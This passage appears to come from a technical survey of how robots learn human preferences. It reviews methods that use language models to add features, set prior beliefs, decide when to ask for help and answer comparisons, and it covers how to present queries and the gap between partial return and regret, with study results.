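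1. **Add.** The model checks whether the current features already cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** The model states the intention behind the remark, such as protecting electronics, and widens any feature that fits. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices, which includes the phone next to it.
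3. **Mask.** The model goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses language only to identify which features matter, so if someone types "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further".

Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains the second step in Chu (2026), *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*. He says language models learn that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working" because people have written so often about ruined phones and computers.

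FLEX scored at least 0.91 on each of seven simulated navigation problems, where 0 is the worst possible robot behaviour and 1 is the best. A system that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. When GPT-4o rewrote the whole feature list in one step, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, so dividing the work into steps made the results more reliable.

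Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system, both for doing the task well and for understanding what they meant. But the researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and these were exactly what a language model would expect. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone might want coffee kept away from a laptop only because it is borrowed, and not mind a few drops on their old phone. The widened feature replaces the original one, so the robot has a single weight for both devices and can't learn to treat them differently.

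### Turning an instruction into a starting belief

A language model can also guess the weights. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, describe a route planner whose features are ten concepts such as safety, speed and scenery. The user might type that they are taking the family for a drive in the countryside and aren't in a hurry. The program asks a language model several times for weights that fit this instruction. The replies vary, and the program turns them into a starting belief:

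P(w | instruction) ∝ exp(−β_L × average distance from w to the model's weight lists)

Here β_L sets how quickly the probability falls as w moves away from the model's suggestions. The user then answers comparisons, and the program updates the belief by Bayes' rule as before.

The user can therefore overrule the model, but doing so takes more answers. In the coffee example, suppose a language model gives the careful, balanced and hurried candidates starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the person is hurried. If they choose the fast motion three times, the hurried candidate's probability rises to 0.64. With equal starting probabilities, one such answer would have raised it to 0.59, so the bad guess adds about two questions.

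Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the model for a range for each weight and giving zero probability to everything outside it. If a range leaves out the true weight, no number of answers can correct the error. This version did worse than the first in both of their test environments.

In one of those environments, a simulated household robot, a method that learned only from five comparisons predicted 82% of new preferences. Adding instructions interpreted by Mistral-7B, a small open model, raised this to 92%. Using GPT-4o-mini instead raised it only to 83%, and the resulting plans were much worse than those from comparisons alone, because the model produced badly wrong weights for some instructions. In the routing tests, the advantage of using language shrank with more comparisons.

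### Choosing questions that people can answer

MAPLE also uses a language model to screen questions. MAPLE ranks pairs of trajectories by how uncertain the answer is, then goes down the list until the model classifies one as answerable. The model bases this classification on the user's earlier comments about which questions were hard.

In the routing tests, users could answer 64% of all pairs but only 43% of the top-ranked ones. The ranking formula probably explains the difference. It averages the probability of the less likely answer across the candidates. The main coffee question would score 0.25 and two identical motions would score 0.5, so the formula has the same flaw as volume removal.

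Mahmud and colleagues found that screening with the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to about 58%. This matches the model's approval rates. It approved 72% of the answerable questions and 38% of the others, so out of 100 top-ranked questions it would approve 31 of the 43 answerable ones and 22 of the other 57. But 58% is still lower than the 64% for randomly chosen pairs, which suggests that a better ranking rule, such as information gain, might have helped as much as the language model did. The users were all simulated, so nobody has shown that the model can predict which questions real people find hard.

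*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list the attributes of similar objects and to word the question, but calculates outside the model which attribute has the highest information gain. Suppose a robot has to fetch one of four mugs. Three are white and one is blue, while two are tall and two are short. Asking about height provides 1 bit of information and asking about colour provides 0.81, so the robot asks whether the person wants a tall mug. In a test on 120 scenes, the system identified the right object in 88.5% of cases.

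### Deciding whether to ask at all

Someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot could ask which one they mean, or it could work out that metal doesn't belong in a microwave. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for making this decision:

1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
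2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even when the model's probabilities are unreliable. The researchers label the correct action in N example situations and calculate a score for each one, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. If the robot may fail in a share ε of cases, then

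threshold = 1 − q, where q is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

The brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and a permitted failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st smallest score, so the correct action reaches the threshold in at least 341 of the 400 examples. It should do so about as often in new situations of the same kind. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter version. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

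With a poor model, the robot asks more questions but doesn't fail more often. When the success target was 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of kitchen tasks with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list.

In another experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials with KnowNo, compared with 38% when it never asked. With KnowNo, the arm needed help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% under a simpler rule with about the same success rate. That is a useful reduction, but the arm still asked at least one question in 92% of trials with KnowNo.

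The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the second assumption. The robot generates several possible motions, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model choose among the results or reject them all. If rejecting them all is the only option that reaches the threshold, the robot asks the person to take over and show it what to do.

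They also reduce the model's overconfidence by having it list what the person might have meant:

P(option | instruction) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) P(θ | instruction)

Each θ is a possible intention. If the model is told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it has to account for the possibility that the user is left-handed, even if every available motion goes to the right. When a real arm sorted cups, people had to intervene in 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to intervene. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold using complete attempts at a task, because one doubtful choice can affect everything that follows.

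None of these thresholds separates questions about facts from questions about taste. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version, and sorts them by what a robot would need to know to resolve them. If someone asks for coffee in a mug and there is a glass mug and a ceramic one, the robot should ask which to use, but it shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and similar methods typically either always asked or never asked, whatever the kind of ambiguity.

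Ivanova and colleagues tested GPT-4 and older or smaller models, so newer models may do better. But *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports a related weakness in six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. When models asked a person why the robot had failed, they gave the right diagnosis 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the person did. However, the cost of asking didn't affect how often they asked.

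### Letting a model answer the comparisons

A vision-language model can also replace the person entirely. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), the model receives a description of the task and two images. It first describes and compares the images in writing, then, given a second prompt, turns this text into a preference. A neural network learns a reward from thousands of these preferences, much as it would from a person's.

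The model's judgment depends on the images it is given. *VARP* (2025) points out that such systems often judge a whole trajectory by its final image. In the coffee task, both motions end with the cup in the same place, so the final images would be identical even if one motion passed over the keyboard. *VARP* draws the robot's path onto the image, and *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frames. Both methods would probably reveal the route, but they don't show speed well.

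Model answers also have faults of their own. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found that the model's choice depended on the order of the clips, often favouring the second, and that it attributed details of one clip to the other. They therefore have the model describe each clip separately before comparing them, and let it decline to answer when it can't see a clear difference. Since each query costs computing time, a small network learns to predict when the model will decline, and the program chooses questions by

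score = P(the model answers) × information gain

On six simulated tasks, robots trained this way succeeded about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for *RL-VLM-F*. Most of the gain came from two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button. The system also starts with a rough reward that the model writes as code, so better questions account for only part of the improvement.

A robot can use a model for the easy questions only. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) has a small model label the pairs it can judge with high confidence and passes the rest to a more reliable source. This cut the number of answers needed from that source by up to 80% with no loss of performance. For a household robot, the reliable source could be the owner. But the model may predict with high confidence that people prefer the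 slow, wide route past a laptop, and then an owner in a hurry would never be asked.

### A general reward model

All these systems learn a new reward for each task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model for many tasks and robots. The model takes a video and an instruction, and estimates after each frame how much of the task the robot has completed. The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people.

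For a successful attempt, the researchers assume steady progress, so the target halfway through is 0.5. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, which may go well until the robot drops the cup. They therefore also train the model to pick the better of two videos. Nobody had to label these comparisons, because the researchers constructed pairs with a known answer:

- a successful attempt and a failed one, or two attempts that got different distances
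- a video of the requested task and a video of another task
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards

The model ranked successful, mediocre and failed attempts from a set of 976 new trajectories collected at three institutions. It scored 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, and the best competing model scored 0.50. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

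The rewards were also good enough to train real robots. An arm that initially succeeded at a task 20% of the time reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice, during which people only had to reset the scene. With the competing reward model, the arm reached 55%, partly because that model often assigned the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object.

This is good evidence that a shared model can judge whether a robot has completed its task, but it isn't evidence about personal preference, because none of the constructed pairs compares two successful attempts in different styles. The model also receives eight frames from each training video regardless of length, which keeps it from scoring longer videos higher but hides most differences in speed. It would probably score both coffee motions close to the maximum.

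### Where models and people disagree

To test how well models predict personal preferences, researchers need situations in which several actions are acceptable. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 scenarios for a companion robot at home. In one, the user is upset but concentrating on work, and the robot could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. One hundred people marked actions as appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one they would most want. Seven language models answered the same questions, each playing 16 personalities, and the researchers counted the answers as votes.

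| Method | Matches the person's first choice | Person marked it appropriate | Person marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Most popular action in other scenarios | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Votes from GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Votes from all seven models | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

The models are much better at avoiding unwelcome actions than at finding the one a person wants most. In one scenario, the robot's battery is low and it has a task in 25 minutes. Twelve of 17 people thought it would be appropriate for the robot to keep them company quietly, but only one put that first, and most wanted it to go and charge.

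With a first-choice score of 41%, GPT-5.6 Sol has already made most of the improvement over chance that is possible without knowing the individual. Always choosing the most popular action in each scenario, which requires knowing everyone's answers in advance, would match 49.1% of first choices. No method that treats everyone alike could do better on these data, so exceeding 49.1% would require information about the person. Some of the remaining disagreement may not reflect stable preferences, since more than half the participants changed their first choice when a question was repeated, a problem that a later section covers.

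Giving the models personalities didn't reproduce the variety of human answers. With equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per scenario, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. All seven models also chose quiet, passive behaviour more often than people did. The scenarios were short texts in Chinese, written by a robotics company to cover difficult cases, so the percentages may not carry over to other homes or to robots that people can see moving.

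Telling a model what someone values may not be enough either. *RobotValues* (2026) tested vision-language models on household scenes where values such as safety and privacy conflict. Several models favoured safety and accommodating people over privacy by default, and they had difficulty choosing other actions when told to follow a different value.

In the coffee example, a model can reliably answer the questions on which careful and hurried people agree, but those answers don't help the robot tell which kind of person its owner is. The question that would help is whether the owner prefers slow and wide or fast and direct, and the model can only guess at that. If the model repeats its guess ten times and the robot treats each one as the owner's answer, the robot becomes far too confident. A safer design would count the guess once, as part of the robot's starting belief, and ask the owner the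 question.

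## Presenting questions that people can follow

A question can be very informative for the robot and still confuse the person who has to answer it. People notice what a robot shows them and draw conclusions about what it has learned, but the selection rules described so far assume that people learn nothing from the questions. People also can't attend to every feature at once, so they may judge two motions on something other than what the question was meant to test.

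### What a question reveals about the robot

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that puts away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so that they won't break if they fall. The robot knows from earlier answers that it should stack them, but it is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative question shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and therefore never stacks them. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the owner sees that one option leaves the dishes unstacked and concludes that the robot still doesn't know where they go.

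The robot could instead ask a question that shows what it has learned. Both motions stack the dishes, but one starts low and rises on the way, while the other starts high and comes down. The owner can see that only the height is undecided. But both motions have the same average height, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. A better compromise is to compare a motion that stays low throughout with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes.

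To find such compromises automatically, the program needs a model of what the person believes about the robot. Habibian and colleagues first summarise the robot's knowledge as a list of numbers, z. The program samples weights from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each sample, and records the mean and standard deviation of every feature across these trajectories. A standard deviation near zero means the robot has settled on a value for that feature. In the dish example, the distance between the dishes and the stack might have a mean and standard deviation of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

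The person can't see z, so they have to infer it from the questions. The model assumes they expect the options to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the options in the question. The person updates their belief about z by Bayes' rule, but remembers only the last k questions.

Suppose the owner considers two possibilities equally likely at first. Either the robot knows where to stack the dishes, as above, or it is unsure about both features, and its belief about each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how two kinds of question would change the owner's belief.

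| Options shown (distance from stack, height) | Belief that the robot knows where to stack, after one question | After three such questions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.73 |

By this formula, the clearer question is also fairly informative, because the two heights are far enough apart to offer a real choice. The conflict between clarity and information gets worse as the robot becomes more certain of the height, because the standard deviation in z shrinks and the most informative question becomes a pair of almost identical motions.

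To test the model, the researchers showed 50 people online a series of questions about a robot arm, chosen to be as revealing as possible. After every three questions, people rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences: the arm's height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should end above a bowl. They correctly identified what the robot was unsure about, whether that was height alone or both height and the ball. In a follow-up survey of 50 people, questions about one preference at a time were no clearer than questions about all three (p = .66). That might not hold for a task with ten preferences.

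### Balancing what the robot and the person learn

Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims in one score:

score = information gain + λ × (the person's belief in the true z)

A larger λ (lambda) favours questions that reveal more of what the robot has learned. The balance also shifts towards these questions as consistent answers accumulate, because the information gain of any further question approaches zero. The robot therefore starts with questions that mainly gather information and ends with questions that mainly show what it has learned.

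In simulations, people learned no more about the robot from purely informative questions than from random ones. Purely revealing questions didn't help the robot learn any faster than random ones did. With λ = 1, the robot learned as quickly as with purely informative questions and was about as easy to understand as with purely revealing ones. The result for understanding isn't surprising, because the simulated people interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so studies with real people are a better test.

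In the first of two such studies, ten people taught a Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. For each task, they answered eight purely informative questions and eight from the combined method, without knowing which was which. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on specific parts of the task (p < .01 for each). Their ratings of what the robot had learned by the end did not differ significantly (p = .233), but with only ten people, a modest difference could easily fail to reach significance.

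Ten other people then taught the robot to put away a cup. It had to learn which cup to take, which shelf to use, and whether to place the cup at the front or the back. The researchers prevented it from learning which cup to take, whatever people answered. After 12 purely informative questions, people gave middling ratings on all three preferences. They couldn't tell that the robot had never learned which cup to take, or that it had learned the other two preferences. With the combined method, they recognised both (p < .001).

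The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, and could stop as soon as they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With the combined method, people typically stopped after about six. With purely informative questions, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12, most of which were unnecessary.

Even so, some participants were confused about which part of a question to focus on. One motion might carry the dishes at the right height without stacking them, while the other stacked them but carried them at the wrong height. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on whichever feature mattered more to them. They now suspect that a question can vary several features when its purpose is to reveal what the robot knows, but should vary only one when its purpose is to learn from the answer.

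### Finding what earlier teaching missed

A robot could tell people which feature to look at, but first it has to work out which features need attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for underspecified features in the person's demonstrations. Someone who guides a robot arm ten times might hold a cup level every time but move it past a laptop at distances anywhere from 5 to 40 centimetres. People who control a feature carefully produce similar values each time, so a wide spread suggests they weren't attending to it.

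What counts as a wide spread depends on the feature. The program therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then scores every possible set U of underspecified features:

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Πᵢ P(variance of feature i | ignored if i is in U, attended to if not)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the features. A language model first removes features that hardly anyone would care about, such as distance from an apple, and the program then picks the most probable set.

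A wide spread can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot has to ask. In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations after one of three requests. The robot either asked without comment, first showed the motion it currently considered best, or named the feature it was unsure about. People who watched the robot's motion often misidentified the problem. When the robot named the feature, most people said they concentrated on it.

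The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 in that case, but fell by 0.018 after the request without comment and by 0.016 after the robot's own motion. Most of the benefit, though, came from how the program used the demonstrations. It treated people's new demonstrations as strong evidence about the feature they had been asked to attend to and weak evidence about the rest. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature.

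Naming one feature also led people to control the other features less carefully, even though the researchers had reminded them of all four goals. This was partly because the instructions told people to focus on just what the robot didn't understand.

### Correcting the starting belief

Asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. They use the diagnosis from the demonstrations to sort features into those the person taught well, those that remain underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task.

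Standard active querying starts from the belief the demonstrations produced. If the person paid no attention to how close the arm came to a bystander, the robot may wrongly believe that this distance hardly matters and have to use its first few questions to correct the mistake. The *informed prior* is a starting belief that treats each group differently. The next table gives an example with invented numbers, where ± marks one standard deviation.

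| Feature | Group | Weight according to the demonstrations | Weight in the informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from person | Underspecified | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Distance from apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

Leaving out correlations between features, the formula is:

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ (wᵢ − mᵢ)²)

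Here mᵢ is the expected weight of feature i, and λᵢ is its precision, or 1 divided by the variance. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the previous score.) The laptop's precision stays at 1/0.1² = 100. The distance from the person gets a precision of 0, which discards the evidence about it from the demonstrations. For the apple, the program queries a language model ten times about whether the feature matters, then multiplies the typical precision of the well-taught features by the share of "no" replies. Nine "no" replies out of ten give a precision of 0.9 × 100 = 90, or a standard deviation of about 0.11.

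The robot can then choose questions by information gain as usual. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the distance from the person, so it picks motions that differ in that distance.

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in the coffee scene and in a second simulated scene, where an arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. They tried every way of leaving one or two of the four relevant features underspecified, which gave 20 cases across the two scenes. On average, the behaviour the robot learned with the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than with the standard prior after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the underspecified features were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

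Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified ones. The method therefore depends on diagnosing features correctly. If it classifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot discards good evidence and starts with a worse reward.

### Telling people what to compare

The robot can use the same diagnosis to direct the person's attention. Before a set of questions, it says which feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on that feature when comparing the motions. The program then has to interpret the answers differently, which it does by giving each feature its own β:

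P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ [φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)]))

Every feature has the same β unless an explanation names one. The named feature then keeps its β, and β is set to zero for all the others, as if the person couldn't see them.

Suppose someone's weights are 3 for distance from the laptop and 1 for distance from people. Motion A stays clear of the laptop but passes close to a person, and motion B does the opposite. If each feature is 1 in the better motion and 0 in the worse one, this person picks A 88% of the time when judging the motions as a whole, but picks B 73% of the time when judging only the distance from people. An explanation that focuses the person on one feature can therefore reverse their answer even if their preferences stay the same.

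This makes it risky to assume that people follow the instruction. If someone overlooks it and picks A to protect the laptop, the robot will treat the answer as evidence that they want the arm to come close to people. The program also does nothing to avoid such pairs, because a feature with a β of zero does not affect its calculation of information gain. A cost term that favours pairs differing in only one feature, like the one Bıyık and colleagues tested, should reduce the danger.

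Merker and colleagues tested both ideas with 12 people, who watched pairs of simulated motions in the coffee scene. They compared the standard belief and the informed prior, each with and without explanations. In every condition, people answered ten questions after demonstrations that neglected the laptop and ten after demonstrations that neglected the person. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001). The two helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002).

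Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). Perceived workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But explanations didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). The survey measured this only indirectly, by asking whether the questions covered important parts of the task or wasted effort on unimportant ones. People didn't significantly prefer any of the four conditions overall.

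These results show what explanations can do under good conditions. The explanation always named the right feature, a simulated demonstrator had supplied the flawed teaching, and the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue. They used simulated motions because a real arm can't safely perform every option. A robot that filtered out the dangerous options and showed only acceptable behaviour might never learn what people reject.

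### How a narrow focus can harm later learning

When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the simulated robot learned quickly from the first few explained questions, but its behaviour got worse as more answers came in. This happened because the overall length of the list of weights is limited. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.8 on the laptop and 0 on distance from people. If the answers raise the second weight to 0.8, the first can be at most 0.6, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The robot now protects the laptop less, even though none of the answers were about the laptop.

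The robot could correct this if some answers showed how the person trades one distance against the other. But people are told in the explanation to ignore the laptop, and the program assumes that they do. More answers therefore make the robot surer that the person wants the arm to keep its distance, but they don't show how much laptop clearance the person would give up for that.

Participants noticed the same limitation. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot resolves each feature, but they haven't tested when to do so, or whether changing the instruction partway would confuse people.

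In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard belief eventually gave worse results than leaving them out, but with real people it improved the reward after ten questions. One likely reason is that simulated people weigh every feature consistently even without guidance. Real people probably benefit more from having less to think about, at least over a short series of questions.

### Asking about a feature directly

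The robot could also ask about a feature outright. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three types of question. In a *label query*, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was correct. In a *demonstration query*, it moves to a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. Their *feature query* asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether a bottle must always start at the same angle. (Basu and colleagues use the same term for asking which feature decided a particular choice.)

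To learn what people ask when they are the learners, one study first had twelve people watch videos of unfamiliar tasks with coloured blocks and bins, then question the experimenter. Each person asked roughly 41 questions, and 82% were feature queries. Most could be answered yes or no. People accompanied 59% of their feature queries with a gesture or action, such as trying several grips on a block while asking whether the grip mattered.

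Eighteen other people then taught kitchen skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, and answered two questions of each type. Thirteen thought feature queries were the smartest. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, though the overall differences in ease weren't statistically significant. The table shows the average times in seconds.

| Type of question | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer |
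|---|---|---|
| Label query | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration query | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature query | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Several people, none of them native English speakers, misunderstood a feature query and needed the experimenter to repeat it. Excluding these cases, people took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer a feature query. The comparison between question types is only a rough guide, because the researchers always paired each type with the same skill and scripted the questions in advance.

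A robot can make its questions easier to follow by showing what it means. Simon could tilt the bottle while asking about its angle, so nobody had to understand a phrase such as "end-effector orientation". But yes-or-no answers can leave out conditions. One person answered yes to a question about pouring cereal, then explained in the survey that the motion would work only with a full box.

A feature query can also show that a feature matters without showing how much. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether an uncertain feature matters and collecting detailed teaching only if it does. Comparisons could provide that teaching.

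### What people expect as the questions continue

People who have answered several questions expect to see the robot improve, but choosing questions by information gain often disappoints them. As *Improving through Interaction* explains, this rule favours options that the robot currently rates as equally good but whose features differ as much as possible. With a linear reward and feature values spread evenly around zero, such options tend to have rewards near zero, about halfway between the best and the worst. The robot may therefore show people mediocre motions even when its estimate of their preferences is almost exact.

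CMA-ES, an alternative search method that needs only rankings, draws new options from around the current best area and moves that area towards the options the person ranks highly. The options improve, but they are often too similar to rank reliably. The proposed combination, CMA-ES-IG, draws many options in the same way, sorts them into clusters, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. This keeps the options good while making them easier to tell apart.

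Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions through gestures. They felt that the robot adapted to them significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with the other two, and they found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than plain CMA-ES. When they ranked the methods, with 2 points for first place and 0 for last, CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

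However, visible improvement is a poor guide to how much the robot has learned. In simulations with four features, information gain estimated people's weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG (an average score of 0.93 against 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), even though its options never seemed to get better. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 against 0.37. For a task with few features, a designer may therefore have to choose between faster learning and a more satisfying experience. Showing the robot's best motion separately may not be enough, because the study's interface already had a button for this and people still preferred options that improved.

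People also have expectations about when a robot should ask. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach the robot Simon concepts such as "house" by arranging paper shapes. When Simon asked no questions, people overestimated how much it had learned, and only six taught the concept exactly. When it asked questions, people judged its progress more accurately but underestimated it, so they kept teaching after Simon had finished learning and the questions saved no time overall.

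Some of Simon's questions seemed random to people. Simon could ask them to replace only one of two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to ask an uninformative question before it could ask a useful one. People often recognised these uninformative questions and declined to answer them. Some also felt sidelined when Simon asked something after every example. Two-thirds preferred a version that waited for an invitation to ask over one that decided when to ask. Each version had learned a different concept, though, which may have influenced the choice.

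### A checklist for presenting a query

- **Name the feature in everyday words.** If it is hard to describe, have the robot demonstrate the difference.
- **Keep settled features fixed.** If the robot knows that it should stack the dishes, it should stack them in every option.
- **Check what else differs between the options.** A program that assumes people will ignore a feature won't keep that feature constant.
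- **Match the calculation to the instruction.** Store the wording with each answer, so that the program knows whether the person was judging one feature or the whole motion.
- **Widen the focus after a few answers.** Include some questions that trade the newly learned feature against those the person taught earlier.
- **Leave room for qualified answers.** People may need to say "it depends", replay the motions or save an earlier favourite for reference.
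- **Show unsafe options in simulation.** The robot still needs to learn what people would reject.
- **Show progress regularly.** Perform the current best motion every few questions, and say what remains uncertain.
- **Let people choose when to answer.** If a question is only a step towards a more useful one, explain that or leave it out.

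## Checking that people answered the question the robot meant

A robot can learn the wrong thing even when a person watches two clips carefully, finds the choice easy and answers honestly, because "Which is better?" doesn't specify what to judge. The person might compare what happened in the clips, how good the decisions were, or how well placed the robot is at the end. The robot's choice model assumes one of these, but people often don't know which.

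### Outcomes, decisions and prospects

Suppose a self-driving van earns 50 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every minute of driving. It can also earn 3 points by dropping off a letter in a side street. The van is at a junction, ten minutes from the customer by the main road. Three clips show what it might do in the next two minutes:

- It takes the main road and is then 8 minutes from the customer.
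- It delivers the letter in the side street, which leaves it 14 minutes away.
- It tries a lane that is blocked half the time. The lane happens to be clear, so the van is only 3 minutes away. If the lane had been blocked, the van would have been 20 minutes away.

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards collected within a segment. The side-street clip scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the other two score −2.

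*Change in expected return* also counts how the van's prospects changed:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

V is the total reward the van can expect from a position if it makes the best decisions from then on. At the junction, V is 50 − 10 = 40. After the clear lane it is 47, which gives that clip a score of −2 + 47 − 40 = 5.

*Segment regret* measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

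segment regret = Σ [V(position) − Q(position, decision)]

Q is the van's expected total if it makes that decision now and the best ones afterwards. It averages over everything that could have happened, so luck doesn't affect it. For the lane, Q is −2 + 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 30 = 36.5, which gives a regret of 3.5 even though the lane was clear.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Segment regret |
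|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Side street | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Lane, happens to be clear | −2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The side street has the best outcome within the clip, the lane leaves the van with the best prospects, and the main road is the best decision. Without chance events, change in expected return is the negative of segment regret, so only partial return would rank the routes differently.

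Most programs that learn from segments, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, use partial return, the sum of rewards within a segment, in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose someone prefers the main road clip to the side street clip because taking the main road was the better decision. Both clips contain two minutes of driving, so their rewards differ only in whether the letter is delivered. The program therefore infers that this person would rather the letter stayed undelivered.

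This problem mostly disappears when the robot shows trajectories that run to the end of the task. If two such trajectories start from the same position and involve no chance events, partial return and regret predict the same answers. The problem is worst for clips that stop partway, because people have to imagine what comes next.

### What people seem to judge

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most people would probably ignore partial return. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty and the speeding car hasn't received one yet.

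To see how people answer, researchers built a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid of streets. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for driving and small rewards for coins. Participants learned these values by playing, then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

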